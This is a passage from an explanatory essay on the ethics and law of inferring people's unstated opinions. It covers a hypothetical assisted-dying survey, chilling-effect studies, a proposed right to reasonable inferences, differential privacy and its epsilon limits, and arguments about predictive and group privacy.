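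One objection to predicting unstated opinions is that the model returns an answer even for someone who hasn't decided. Suppose Ana has no settled view on assisted dying, but a chatbot infers that she is against it and tailors its answers to that view. The prediction could then help create the opinion it was meant to detect. A chatbot that used Ana's answers only as part of a group estimate wouldn't have this effect, so the objection is stronger against tailoring than against setting a common policy.

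The empirical claim has some support. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by a fifth or more, with no similar drop in the comparison groups. In a 2016 experiment with 255 participants, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring the internet, then asked how willing they were to discuss American airstrikes on Facebook. The reminder made people who felt they were in the minority less willing to speak up, particularly if they thought surveillance was justified.

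Both studies concern people who had reason to think that the government could see what they read or wrote. Neither tested whether people hold back because software might guess their opinions, though the effect probably extends to that case. People can't censor themselves because of an inference they never hear about, so when developers tell participants about one, they help with consent but could make some participants more guarded in their answers.

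American courts have required more than this before hearing a case. Richards describes *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision about the US Army's surveillance of domestic political activity. People the Army had watched said that the program deterred them from exercising their rights and that the government might misuse the information later. The Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" alone was not enough. Richards thinks the courts are wrong to dismiss such harms.

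Richards also reports a different objection from the judge Richard Posner, who argues that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by sifting data because it isn't sentient, and that sifting keeps people from seeing most of the data. Nobody will read all 480,000 guesses about assisted dying. But Richards is concerned with the power that information gives whoever holds it, including the power to persuade, discriminate and blackmail, and an official who can search Ana's row has that power even before reading it.

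*Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards by critics who share his worries, calls intellectual privacy too narrow and politically fraught as a basis for policy. It instead recommends limiting technologies that make broad and indiscriminate surveillance possible, whatever the subject.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Jones could have kept quiet about his truck if he had known what it suggested about his vote. People often can't tell what their data will reveal, which makes control over it less valuable. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) mentions that third parties have used Facebook data to infer people's political stances on abortion.

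In their 2019 article, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people some control over the data organizations collect about them but very little over the inferences drawn from it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct and delete them are weaker than for other personal data. They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. An inference would qualify if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. It would also qualify if it is hard to verify but is used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. They leave open whether the law should require both conditions.

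Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, an organization would have to explain:

- why it is acceptable to use these data as a basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and acceptable for it
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. Any damage to privacy or reputation would have to be proportionate to the expected benefit, and Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want organizations to judge that alone. These requirements would apply only to large-scale use, so developers could still run the experiments they need to find out whether a method is reliable.

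The developer of the assisted dying survey would have a fair answer to the first demand if it had told Ana what her answers were for. It could meet the second by explaining that predicted votes help it find statements with broad support. Reliability would be harder to show, because the developer would have to justify the large errors that Lequeu and colleagues found for the worst-predicted groups. A company that guessed Ana's view from her shopping would probably fail to meet the first demand.

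This proposal doesn't treat guessing as a wrong in itself. It would let a company that gave good reasons keep inferring people's opinions, including some they would rather keep private, so it wouldn't satisfy Rumbold and Wilson. But it also covers data that people published intentionally, where Mainz sees no objection.

### When the guess is wrong

Some of the guesses in Ana's row are bound to be wrong. Suppose Ana, who nursed her mother through dementia, strongly supports advance consent, but the software has recorded her as an opponent. It has attributed to her an opinion she doesn't hold, and she can't correct a record that she doesn't know exists. People do mind this. One Austrian sued the national postal service after its software assigned him an affinity for a political party.

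It is less clear that a false guess violates privacy. Mainz finds it strange to say that someone violates your right to privacy by forming a false belief about you. If privacy means that other people don't know certain facts about you, someone who guesses wrong hasn't learned those facts, and your privacy is intact.

Munch, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, accepts this account of privacy but gives a different account of the right to it. In one of Munch's cases, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she ends up with only false beliefs about Linda. Munch argues that Shoshana has still violated Linda's right, because every such violation involves inquiry, which means taking steps to find something out. An inquiry can violate the right even if it fails. Using an X-ray device to spy on someone is an inquiry, but buying it for that purpose isn't yet one. By the same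 reasoning, a developer might violate Ana's right by running a model on her to predict her opinions, but wouldn't violate anyone's right by building the model.

The developer could say that it was inquiring into what 1,000 people think and had no particular interest in her. That defence may fail, because Munch extends the account to people who take such steps without meaning to find anything out. But inquiry is only a necessary condition for a violation, so we can't tell from Munch's account whether this inquiry is wrongful.

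In *Analogous Wrongs*, Schneider (2024) proposes that privacy violations are beliefs or knowledge about others that rest on illicit reasons, much as direct discrimination is treating someone worse on an illicit ground such as race or gender. On this view, if the model had marked Ana as an opponent of advance consent because she was Catholic, she could object to that reasoning even if the guess was right. Ding and colleagues' system, which predicts people's answers from demographic traits, seems more exposed to this complaint than one that uses only their votes.

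Better accuracy can't satisfy all of these critics, because a more accurate model attributes fewer false opinions to people but exposes more of their true ones. Developers can reduce misattribution in other ways, such as recording a 20% chance of agreement as 20% rather than as a "no". They could also show Ana her row and let her correct it, but to do that they would have to keep the guesses linked to her name, which people who worry about permanence want them to avoid.

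### Guesses that find other uses

Someone who sees nothing wrong with guessing a person's opinion might still worry about who will get the guess later. Richards points out that companies and governments pass personal data to each other. Governments have bought consumer databases or obtained them by subpoena, and the US government has admitted giving insurers data from license-plate readers at border crossings. A developer that promises to use Ana's row only for its chatbot may later have to hand it over, or may sell the business that holds it.

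Advertisers already use guesses about people's politics and religion. In June 2025 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, reported that advertisers on X had used categories relating to political opinions and religious beliefs to decide who would see their ads. The European Commission did something similar in 2023, when it ran ads on X promoting a proposed law against child sexual abuse material and excluded users whom X associated with terms such as Brexit, Marine Le Pen and the German party AfD. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the Commission had unlawfully processed data revealing political opinions, and reprimanded it.

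These views were mostly inferred. A user who often posts about Marine Le Pen may be a supporter, an opponent or a journalist, and the advertiser can exclude that person without knowing which.

The American visa cases mix stated and inferred views. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other groups that the United States classes as terrorist. Officials could then revoke the students' visas. The students had stated the views in their own posts, but many people who join a protest or criticize Israel's government have never said that they support Hamas, so labeling them as supporters would be an inference. A student labeled by mistake could lose the chance to finish a degree and the right to stay in the country.

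These cases show that governments and companies want to know people's politics and will act on weak evidence, which is a reason to expect that others would want Ana's row. But none of the cases began with a developer trying to find out what people wanted from a chatbot, and they don't show how often such data leak or are passed on.

Munch argues in the dissertation that the risk of abuse may also be part of what makes prying itself wrong. Munch compares prying to buying rat poison to kill someone, which does no harm by itself but is a step in a wrongful plan. The developer has no such plan, so at most it is careless with something others could misuse.

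Munch suggests there may be a compelling case for banning predictive algorithms when there is no legitimate cause for using them. Supporters of inference would answer that they have such a cause, because so few of the participants with serious disabilities had judged any given statement. That would justify predicting the others' answers for long enough to estimate what the group thinks, but not keeping those predictions on file under people's names.

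## The case that learning from statistics violates no one's privacy

Suppose the developer of the assisted dying survey deletes every guess in Ana's row and publishes only the general finding that most people who want doctors to be free to refuse also oppose advance consent for people with dementia. Ana's employer, who has heard her say that doctors should be free to refuse, reads the finding and concludes that she probably opposes advance consent too. Many researchers who design privacy protections for statistics would say that the developer hasn't violated Ana's privacy, because the finding would have been much the same without her data. Some philosophers and lawyers would also defend the developer, but on the grounds that knowing or guessing something about Ana doesn't by itself wrong her. They think that whether she is wronged depends on how people get the information and what they do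 with it.

### Mary's insurance premium

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, tells a parable about a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premium. The premium would have gone up whether or not she had taken part in the study. The finding also helps her by persuading her to join a program to quit. Dwork, a computer scientist who helped introduce differential privacy in 2006, concludes that the harm to Mary came from the finding, not from her participation. A privacy guarantee should therefore protect people from harm that comes from taking part, without preventing studies from reaching such findings.

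An older standard would have counted Mary's case as a breach. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a published statistic discloses something about a person if it lets anyone determine a fact about that person more accurately than they could without it. Dwork's best-known objection is that someone who already knows that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out Gross's height from a survey of Lithuanian women, even if Gross had nothing to do with the survey.

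Dwork and a colleague turned this into a proof that useful statistics can't meet a standard like Dalenius's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) reply in *Inferential or Differential* that the proof's practical importance is unclear, because it represents the snooper as a computer program and a human snooper might behave differently. But Mary's case doesn't depend on the proof. Anyone who knows that she smokes can apply the finding to her, and a study could prevent this only by hiding the link between smoking and cancer.

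### What ε limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one includes an extra person. Run the same procedure *K* on both. *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

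Adding or removing one person can't make any output more than *e*^ε times as likely, where *e* is about 2.718. This requires some randomness in the procedure, usually noise added to the results.

Whoever runs the system chooses ε (epsilon). At zero, the results would be equally likely whoever took part, so they would contain no information about anybody. Larger values allow more accurate results but give less protection. Suppose that if Ana stays out of the survey, there is a 5% chance that her employer will read the published results and pass her over for promotion. The table shows the highest this risk could be if she takes part. In the first three rows, it is 5% times *e*^ε. In the last row, the limit is slightly lower than that, because the 95% chance that she isn't passed over can shrink by at most a factor of 20.1, to about 4.7%.

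| ε | *e*^ε | Highest possible risk if Ana takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |

*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) applies the same arithmetic to a test of whether a person's data is in a dataset. If the test wrongly flags 5% of people whose data isn't in it, then at an ε of 1 it can correctly flag at most about 14% of people whose data is. At an ε of 3, the guarantee puts almost no limit on how many it can correctly flag.

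Privacy losses also add up, so ten analyses of the same data, each with an ε of 0.1, can have a combined ε of 1. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, complicated because people's data end up in many databases and analyses over a lifetime.

The arithmetic also explains why studies can still produce general knowledge. If two datasets differ by *k* people instead of one, the limit becomes *k* times ε. With an ε of 0.1, a married couple who share a secret have a limit of 0.2, which is still strong protection. For 100 people it is 10, and *e*^10 is about 22,000, so there is effectively no limit on how much their shared opinions can affect the results. The designers wanted this because a study of smoking is meant to find patterns in the data of thousands of smokers.

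### Predicting the race of North Carolina voters

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Before the Bureau published the results, Kenny and colleagues tested a trial version on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. They predicted each voter's race or ethnicity from surname and the makeup of the local population. The predictions were about as accurate with the new protection as with the 2010 data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect privacy universally.

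In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) called it a common but serious mistake to treat statistical inference as a privacy violation. They gave the example of a 40-year-old smoker. Researchers had discovered before he was born that smoking causes cancer, so the discovery can't have violated his privacy. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack," they wrote. They added that the North Carolina predictions described a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, so a voter who moved across the country might get a different prediction even though their ethnicity was the same.

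A good argument for their view is that it's hard to say who would have wronged Mr. S. The patients in the studies gave information about themselves, and the researchers had never heard of him. If the finding violated his privacy, it also violated every other smoker's. The researchers would then have needed permission from all smokers, including those not yet born, which would make medical research impossible.

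*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which concerns the 2020 census, states that an unwanted inference about a person is a privacy breach only if including that person's information caused it. In the paper's example, someone draws a conclusion about a census respondent called Jessie from results that leave out Jessie's record. They are relying on what Jessie's community is like and have learned nothing about how Jessie differs from it.

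Researchers still use a similar baseline. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) examines attacks meant to find out whether a model was trained on a person's data. It counts such an attack as a privacy threat only if the attack reveals more than population statistics already do.

Some defenders make a weaker claim than the title of the 2021 statement suggests. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, agree that a smoker in Mary's position has suffered no privacy violation but accept that the study has harmed him. They distinguish the ethics of using a statistical inference from the privacy harm of collecting and using a person's own data. Kifer and colleagues say they use "privacy" for what lawyers and ethicists often call confidentiality. Someone could accept every theorem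 about differential privacy and still think that Ana's employer was wrong to guess her opinion.

### People who never took part

Ana's colleague Ben turned down the survey. The developer publishes a table of opinions by age, occupation and religion, with a very small ε. Ben's employer knows that he is a 58-year-old Catholic nurse, looks up people like him in the table, and concludes that he opposes assisted dying. Differential privacy promises participants that they will be hardly worse off than if they had stayed out, but the employer was able to guess Ben's opinion even though he did stay out.

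Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, tested how accurate such guesses can be. One of the datasets held census-style answers from 30,718 adults. Cormode treated a fact such as marital status as secret, obtained differentially private counts of how often it occurred with each level of education, type of job and so on, and used them in a simple prediction program. The program was about as accurate for people whose records Cormode had left out of the counts as for people whose records were included.

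It predicted marital status with at least 80% confidence for roughly a quarter of the adults, but occupation for only 1%. On some of the tests, 85% of these confident predictions were correct. The experiment shows that noise large enough to hide each person's record can leave the pattern clear enough to use on someone else. But none of the predictions concerned opinions, and marital status is seldom much of a secret, so the experiment doesn't show how well an employer could guess Ben's views.

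Cormode accepts that none of this breaks the guarantee of differential privacy. But a snooper who feels confident in a guess about Ben doesn't care whether Ben contributed data. Most snoopers also couldn't afford to run a large genetic study, but they can use its published results for free. Publication therefore makes a real difference to what others can find out about people like Ben, even if no one person's participation does.

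Kifer and colleagues, whose work Facebook funded, discuss a case closer to politics. Researchers could learn, with differential privacy, that certain Facebook "Likes" go with certain political views, and anyone could then guess the politics of a user whose Likes are public. They attribute the loss of privacy to the user's decision to leave the Likes visible, but concede that the guess might feel like a privacy harm to someone who didn't know what the Likes revealed. Rumbold and Wilson consider that ignorance decisive because they think people can't waive a right by accident.

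Mary's cancer risk also differs from an opinion. She didn't know about her risk until the study appeared, so she wasn't keeping it from anybody, and the news may save her life. Ben already knows what he thinks about assisted dying and may have chosen not to say. Learning the pattern doesn't help him. But if he has a complaint, it is more plausibly against the employer who applied the pattern to him than against the developer who published it.

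Ana's position is different again, because the developer has her twenty answers. Fioretto and colleagues explain that participants usually trust one organization with their raw data, and the mathematical limit applies to what it releases. A developer could publish its totals with a tiny ε and still keep 480 guesses about Ana in its own files. Publishing those guesses under her name would fail the test badly. The model's 80% confidence that she opposes advance consent comes largely from her own answers, and different answers could have reversed the prediction. The statisticians' argument is therefore a good defense of publishing the totals, but it doesn't justify publishing her row or settle whether the developer should have calculated it for its own use.

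### Whether knowing something can wrong anyone

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 article "The Right to Privacy" would excuse more, because it denies that anyone has a right that a fact about them not be known. People do have rights that restrict how others learn facts about them and what others do with those facts, as Pomona College's course notes *Doubts About the Right to Privacy* explain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Thomson as a skeptic about privacy because she thinks other rights, notably those over one's property and body, already cover everything a right to privacy would protect.

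On this view, an employer who breaks into Ana's desk to read her diary wrongs her because the desk and the diary are hers. A developer that predicts something from answers she gave it hasn't broken into anything that belongs to her. She could still object if the developer had promised to use her answers only for some other purpose, because it would then have broken its promise.

Thomson doesn't think that every unwelcome use is a wrong, either. She imagines acquaintances who share very personal gossip about you, which they learned without violating your rights or anyone's confidence. She thinks that sharing it doesn't violate your rights. Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* asks why she didn't appeal to a right not to be caused distress, which could make sufficiently hurtful gossip a violation.

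Without something like a right against serious distress, Thomson's theory has trouble with the case of Annabel, an actress who posted her DNA online. Brian deduced from it that she had a secret disorder and told the newspapers. He stole nothing and broke no promise. If Thomson's gossips are innocent, it's hard to see why Brian isn't, yet most people would think he had wronged Annabel. A right against serious distress would explain why. It would also place the wrong in telling the newspapers, which fits the view that only the use of information matters.

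Others reject Thomson's starting point. *The right to privacy unveiled* describes an influential account by the philosopher W. A. Parent, on which the right to privacy is a right that others not possess undocumented personal information about you. Ana's opinion on dementia is in no public record, so someone who possessed that information would violate this right even if they never used it. Parent's account doesn't obviously cover guesses, because an employer who is 80% sure of Ana's opinion may not possess any information about it.

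### Regulating what people do with data

In *Data Is What Data Does*, the American privacy lawyer Daniel Solove (2024) argues that the law should look at consequences. Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive categories such as health, religion and political opinions. Solove calls this approach a dead end because the categories are arbitrary, their borders are blurred, and ordinary data can easily stand in for sensitive data, as when a company uses shopping records to guess how someone votes.

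Legislators can't easily write a sensitive-data law that handles guesses about sensitive facts. If the law ignores these guesses, companies can get around it by making them from shopping records. If it treats any data that could support such a guess as sensitive, nearly all personal data qualifies, and Solove thinks most organizations are then breaking the law. Solove would make protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring data, whatever its category.

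By this standard, keeping a guess about Ana on file is riskier than deleting it after a few minutes, and selling it to employers would be worse. So although Solove emphasizes consequences, an unused guess could still break the rules if storing it was dangerous enough.

Solove (2026) adds in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that asking for consent can't solve the problem. Solove's example is the American retailer Target, which predicted from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins that some customers were pregnant. Those customers thought they were revealing only what they had bought. The assisted dying survey is an easier case, because its developer has a list of the 480 remaining statements and could tell Ana that it plans to predict her answers to them. A chatbot company can't describe its inferences in advance if it will only discover later what its users' conversations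 reveal.

A rule about use also works only if someone can see the use. Mary can see her premium on a bill and complain. If Ana's employer passes her over because of a predicted opinion, she will probably hear that another candidate was stronger. If a chatbot tailors its answer to her predicted views, she could notice only by comparing that answer with someone else's. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) observes that inference involves no obvious intrusion and no single moment when someone takes something. On companies that trade in personal data, *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* argues that the law has left individuals to protect themselves by opting out and requesting deletion, and that the structure of the trade makes such self-protection impossible.

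Solove would put the burden on companies. In *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes his proposals for strict data minimization, legal duties to act in people's interests, liability for careless design and harmful algorithms, and review by outsiders. A reader commented that verification would still be a large problem, since it isn't clear how anyone would audit what an AI system infers. With the survey, an inspector could search the database for Ana's row. But a chatbot may work out her politics during a conversation and adjust its answer without storing anything labeled "politics", and an inspector would find that inference much harder to detect.

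Strict data minimization also limits what data a company may hold, even before the company uses it, so these remedies already restrict more than how data is used. Some courts have gone further with biometric data. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* reports that they have treated creating a faceprint, a digital description of someone's face, as significant even when nobody uses it. Ogbogu would regulate the ability to make sensitive inferences, partly through compulsory impact assessments, arguing that users can neither foresee nor control such inferences.

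### What a ban on inference would forbid

Defenders of statistics reply that a general ban on inferring things about people from population patterns would also stop legitimate research. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024) note in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* that preventing such inferences entirely would prevent most scientific knowledge. Epidemiologists study some smokers to learn about the rest. A poll of 1,000 voters is useful only because it lets pollsters estimate the opinions of millions they did not call.

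Critics such as Munch could accept research into general patterns and object only when someone applies a pattern to a particular person to discover what that person thinks. Mary's case combines the two, since scientists discovered the pattern and an insurer applied it to her. A law could forbid employers to predict their staff's politics and still allow polling.

Even this narrower rule would need exceptions. A doctor who tells Mary her risk is applying a population pattern to an individual, and Mary would want to know. A rule against every individual prediction would also block elicitation inference, even for a developer that published only group totals. The rule would have to depend on a prediction's purpose, who sees it and how long they keep it, which is close to what Solove proposes.

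Defenders also argue that if Mary's higher premium is unfair, parliaments can forbid insurers to charge smokers more without banning the study. Parliaments could also forbid employers to act on predicted opinions, but Ana and Ben would then depend on an inspector to discover violations.

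## The case that the harm falls on groups

Some philosophers and lawyers think the harm of inference falls on groups, and that a group, or somebody acting for it, should be able to object. They argue that individual rights, such as the right to refuse consent or demand deletion, can't do much about inference, because a statistical finding would be much the same without any one person's data. Defenders of statistics cite the same fact to argue that a finding wrongs nobody.

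### How 5% of users can expose the rest

The operator of a hypothetical reading app with a million users invites them to post their views on assisted dying on their profiles. Of the 50,000 (5%) who do, 30,000 are in favor and 20,000 are against. The operator then checks what these volunteers read, and finds that 8,000 of the opponents and 3,000 of the supporters read books about religion. So 73% of the volunteers who read such books oppose assisted dying, compared with 40% of all the volunteers.

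Carla reads books about religion and has never told the app what she thinks about assisted dying. If the 950,000 users who didn't give their views are like the volunteers, 209,000 of them read these books too, and the app can label them all as probable opponents. It would be right about 152,000 and wrong about 57,000. A real model would combine many reading habits but work on the same principle.

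The few people who disclose something determine what a company can learn about everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this "the tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. For example, Target predicted which customers were pregnant by studying the purchases of the small number who used its baby shower registry, then searching for similar purchases in other customers' records.

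Carla can't protect herself by keeping quiet, because her silence doesn't change the 73% figure. It wouldn't help much if volunteers withdrew, either. The figure's margin of error is about 0.8 points either way with all 50,000 volunteers, and would be 1.2 points if half withdrew. With only 500 left, it would be about 8 points, which is still precise enough for an advertiser.

These margins hold only if the volunteers are a fair sample. Barocas and Nissenbaum say that one person's refusal loses value as the people who consent become more representative. People who post their views on assisted dying probably feel more strongly about it than people who don't, so the app could be badly wrong about quiet readers like Carla without detecting the error.

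All million users consented to something, but not to the same things:

| Use of data | The 50,000 who posted a view | The 950,000 who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the view on a profile | Agreed | Nothing to show |
| Using reading history to recommend books | Agreed | Agreed |
| Training a model to link reading with opinions | Perhaps, under a clause about "improving our services" | The app doesn't need their data for this |
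| Predicting an opinion from reading history | The app already knows their opinions | Nobody asked them |

The third row is often doubtful in practice. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, say that companies rarely collect customer data explicitly to train models but often try to reuse it for prediction. A clearer notice to the volunteers could fix that problem but not the one in the last row, because the volunteers have no authority to consent for Carla.

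Privacy law mostly deals with the relationship between each user and the company. In her 2021 theory of data governance, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that data also connects users to one another, because a record about one person is valuable largely for what it reveals about others like them. She therefore argues that people should decide through democratic institutions which uses of data are legitimate.

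A company with a language model may not need its own volunteers. The models in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* were not specially trained to guess party preference. They had learned the links between ordinary tastes and politics from text on the web. The writing that made Carla predictable could then have come from strangers who argued on a forum years ago, and no company could ask them all for permission.

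### Predictive privacy

Mühlhoff (2022), in *Predictive Privacy*, compares this danger with two older ones. Someone might break into a confidential file, or identify a person in an anonymous database. In the late 1990s Massachusetts gave researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependents, without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a computer science student, identified the governor's record.

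Better anonymization might have protected the governor, but it wouldn't protect Carla, whose opinion was never in the data. The app could strip every name from the volunteers' records and still train its model on the link between what they read and what they think.

Mühlhoff says an organization violates the predictive privacy of a person or group when it predicts sensitive information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be right. If the app could use its label to decide which news or offers to show Carla, it violates her predictive privacy even if she supports assisted dying.

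Predictive privacy is narrower than Rumbold and Wilson's view that deducing someone's secret can wrong them even if the deduction has no further consequences. A survey developer that guesses Ana's opinion, adds it to a group estimate and deletes it the same day might not violate her predictive privacy, if nobody could have used the guess to treat her differently. A chatbot that tailors its answers to her predicted views without telling her very probably would violate it.

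Like other critics, Mühlhoff thinks the difference between a predictive model and a bank adviser's hunch about a borrower is scale. He therefore treats predictive privacy as a common good that protects equality and fairness in society as well as each person's interests.

Mühlhoff also concludes that people shouldn't be free to decide everything about what they disclose to data companies, because a user who consents is deciding for others too. This is the hardest part of his argument to accept. One of the 50,000 volunteers may be a campaigner whose sister died in pain, and a law that stopped her from posting her opinion would restrict political speech to protect Carla from a guess. A law that let her post it but stopped the app from training on it would be easier to defend, and most of his practical proposals are aimed at companies.

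### Groups that nobody joined

Floridi (2014), in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, observed that the debate over how to open up data while protecting people focused on individual privacy. Floridi later edited a book with two colleagues on whether a group can have privacy of its own, beyond the privacy of each member.

In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) argue that a group can have a right to privacy even if its members don't know it exists. One objection is that groups are too fluid to have rights. The passengers on a bus, for example, become a different group at every stop. Taylor and colleagues reply that a group depends on which property someone has chosen to look for. A person looking for children who need an adult with them will pick out different passengers from a person looking for pensioners who qualify for a discount. In the same way, the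 app creates the group of probable opponents by sorting its users, and the sorting itself may infringe the group's privacy.

Such a group might contain a monk, an atheist who teaches the history of religion, and Carla. Unlike the members of a church or a disability organization, they have never met and have no spokesperson, and the app may sort them differently next week. Yet what some of them do affects what the app infers about the others. If a few hundred more readers of religious books post that they oppose assisted dying, the app will assign a higher probability to Carla opposing it too.

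Taylor and colleagues distinguish a group's interest in not suffering discrimination from an interest in not being a group at all. A religious minority usually wants other people to recognize it and treat it fairly. Carla might prefer that nobody classify her as a probable opponent, even if the app never treats her worse for it. In *A Theory of Group Privacy*, Puri (2020) adds that people can lose autonomy and control over their social identity even when they remain anonymous.

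The assisted dying survey offers a more serious example. Only about two of its 50 participants with serious disabilities judged each statement. Suppose the model fills in the rest and estimates that 70% of the 50 oppose advance consent for people with dementia, and the chatbot begins telling users that disabled people tend to oppose it. The developer has attributed an opinion to disabled people that hardly any of them expressed, even though it has revealed nobody's opinion. Disabled people who support advance consent would have to argue against the chatbot's claim about what they think. Letting each participant see and correct their own row wouldn't solve this, because most disabled people affected by the claim never took part.

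### Shared secrets and shared traits

The term "group privacy" covers two different ideas. A family that holds a private funeral wants to grieve together without outsiders. A football team may want to hide a player's injury from its next opponent, and that interest belongs to the team as well as the player. In both cases the members know something they want to keep within the group.

The members of Carla's group have told each other nothing, so they have no such secret. They need a limit on what outsiders can infer about each of them from a trait they share. Some philosophers accept that families and teams can have a right to keep their secrets, but deny that a group like Carla's can have a right against such inferences.

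They base this on the two main theories of what rights are for. On one theory, rights protect interests. Each reader has an interest in not having the app guess their opinion, but it's hard to identify any further interest belonging to the group. On the other theory, a right gives its holder control over what others must do. The group of probable opponents can't control anything, because its members don't know it exists. If they found out and organized, they would become more like the team, and could then have rights as a group. *A moderate interpretation of group privacy illustrated by cases from disaster management* (2020) also concludes that a right to group privacy makes sense only as a way to protect members' privacy.

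Defenders of group rights can reply that newborn babies have rights they can't exercise, so other people could act for a group that can't act for itself. That answers the objection about control, but defenders still need to identify an interest that belongs to the group. Perhaps the best candidate is the disabled participants' interest in not having a false collective opinion attributed to them, though a skeptic could say that this harms many individual disabled people rather than the group.

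The skeptics seem to have the stronger argument, but even if every right against inference belongs to an individual, people may need to enforce those rights together. Air pollution harms individual lungs, yet people don't deal with it by negotiating with each passing driver. Mühlhoff cites a similar idea, "data pollution", for the effects of one person's disclosures on others.

### Who could bring a claim

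Carla is unlikely to sue over a label she has never seen. Even if she found out, her loss might be too small to justify a lawsuit. If the app stopped showing probable opponents an offer worth €2, for example, the 209,000 readers would lose €418,000 between them.

Courts often make it hard for groups to bring complaints. The European Convention on Human Rights allows groups to bring cases, but Taylor and colleagues reported in 2017 that the European Court of Human Rights didn't let them in practice. Since 2002, the court had allowed organizations to rely on the right to privacy in only about ten cases. It had been more open to claims about mass surveillance, where campaigning organizations could argue on behalf of the public.

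An organization could also act for people who don't know they are at risk, as one chapter of *Group Privacy* suggests for people who unknowingly share a genetic trait. Taylor and colleagues propose letting data protection authorities investigate before any processing starts, without waiting for a complaint. An investigation then wouldn't depend on Carla knowing about her label, provided the authority had enough staff to look for such labels.

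It would be harder to decide what the group wants. Taylor and colleagues describe a news website that adjusts its content for a "male conservative sports fan". One man in this category likes the result and another doesn't care. A third objects because the label is wrong, and a fourth, though labeled correctly, objects because he doesn't want personalized news. Carla's group would be at least as divided, and an organization that campaigns against assisted dying would poorly represent the members who support it.

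The editors themselves have doubts about granting rights to every group that software creates. One person might belong to more than a thousand such groups at once, and the criteria for membership can change in a split second. They think these interests need some other form of protection. They also warn that authorities could assess the risks to a population and then claim to have respected everyone's rights, so they want group privacy to add to individual privacy, not replace it.

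### Whether social science could continue

A group's right to forbid every inference about its members would block the research on smoking and cancer, just as an individual right would. A weaker right would give people as much protection from inference as possible without placing unreasonable burdens on others. The weaker right would probably allow the cancer research, but someone would have to decide which burdens are reasonable.

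Mühlhoff's definition of predictive privacy avoids this problem, because it covers the app's guess about Carla but not a sociologist's study of how religious reading correlates with views on assisted dying. But he also wants to extend the principles of the GDPR to anonymous data, which the regulation doesn't cover. Processing anonymous data would then be forbidden unless the organization had a legal basis for it, as is already the case for personal data. He says this wouldn't be a blanket ban, and wants a political debate about which uses are beneficial. Still, a researcher might need a legal basis to analyze an anonymous opinion poll. Governments would also have more say over which studies of political opinion could go ahead, which should worry anyone who wants to keep political views private from the state.

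### What discrimination law already covers

Perhaps discrimination law already deals with the worst of this harm. Views on assisted dying often follow religion, so an employer that used the app's label to reject applicants would probably turn away many religious people. American law can treat an employer's practice as illegal if it disproportionately affects a protected group without adequate justification, even if the employer never asked about religion. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also covers political opinion, although the Convention doesn't directly bind private companies, only governments.

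But software can sort people by combinations of traits that no law protects. Taylor and colleagues give the example of Joe, a man with little education who lives in a rural area. A lender that refuses him a loan because of this profile may also harm his wife and children. Existing law protects Joe as an individual. The editors think this increasingly fails to address the real problem, which is that the lender created the group and treats it badly.

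Their argument is weaker where the profile stands in for a protected trait, as it may for Carla, and stronger for groups like Joe's and for people who object to being sorted at all. Discrimination law also usually requires someone to show that they received worse treatment. If the chatbot gives Carla different arguments about assisted dying from those it gives other users, it might influence her opinion without denying her any benefit a court would recognize.

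Mühlhoff wants data protection and discrimination law to work together. This seems more promising than choosing between them, since data protection regulators can inspect a company's models before anyone has suffered a loss, and discrimination law has established ways of comparing how a practice affects different groups.

### Collective rights and limits on trained models

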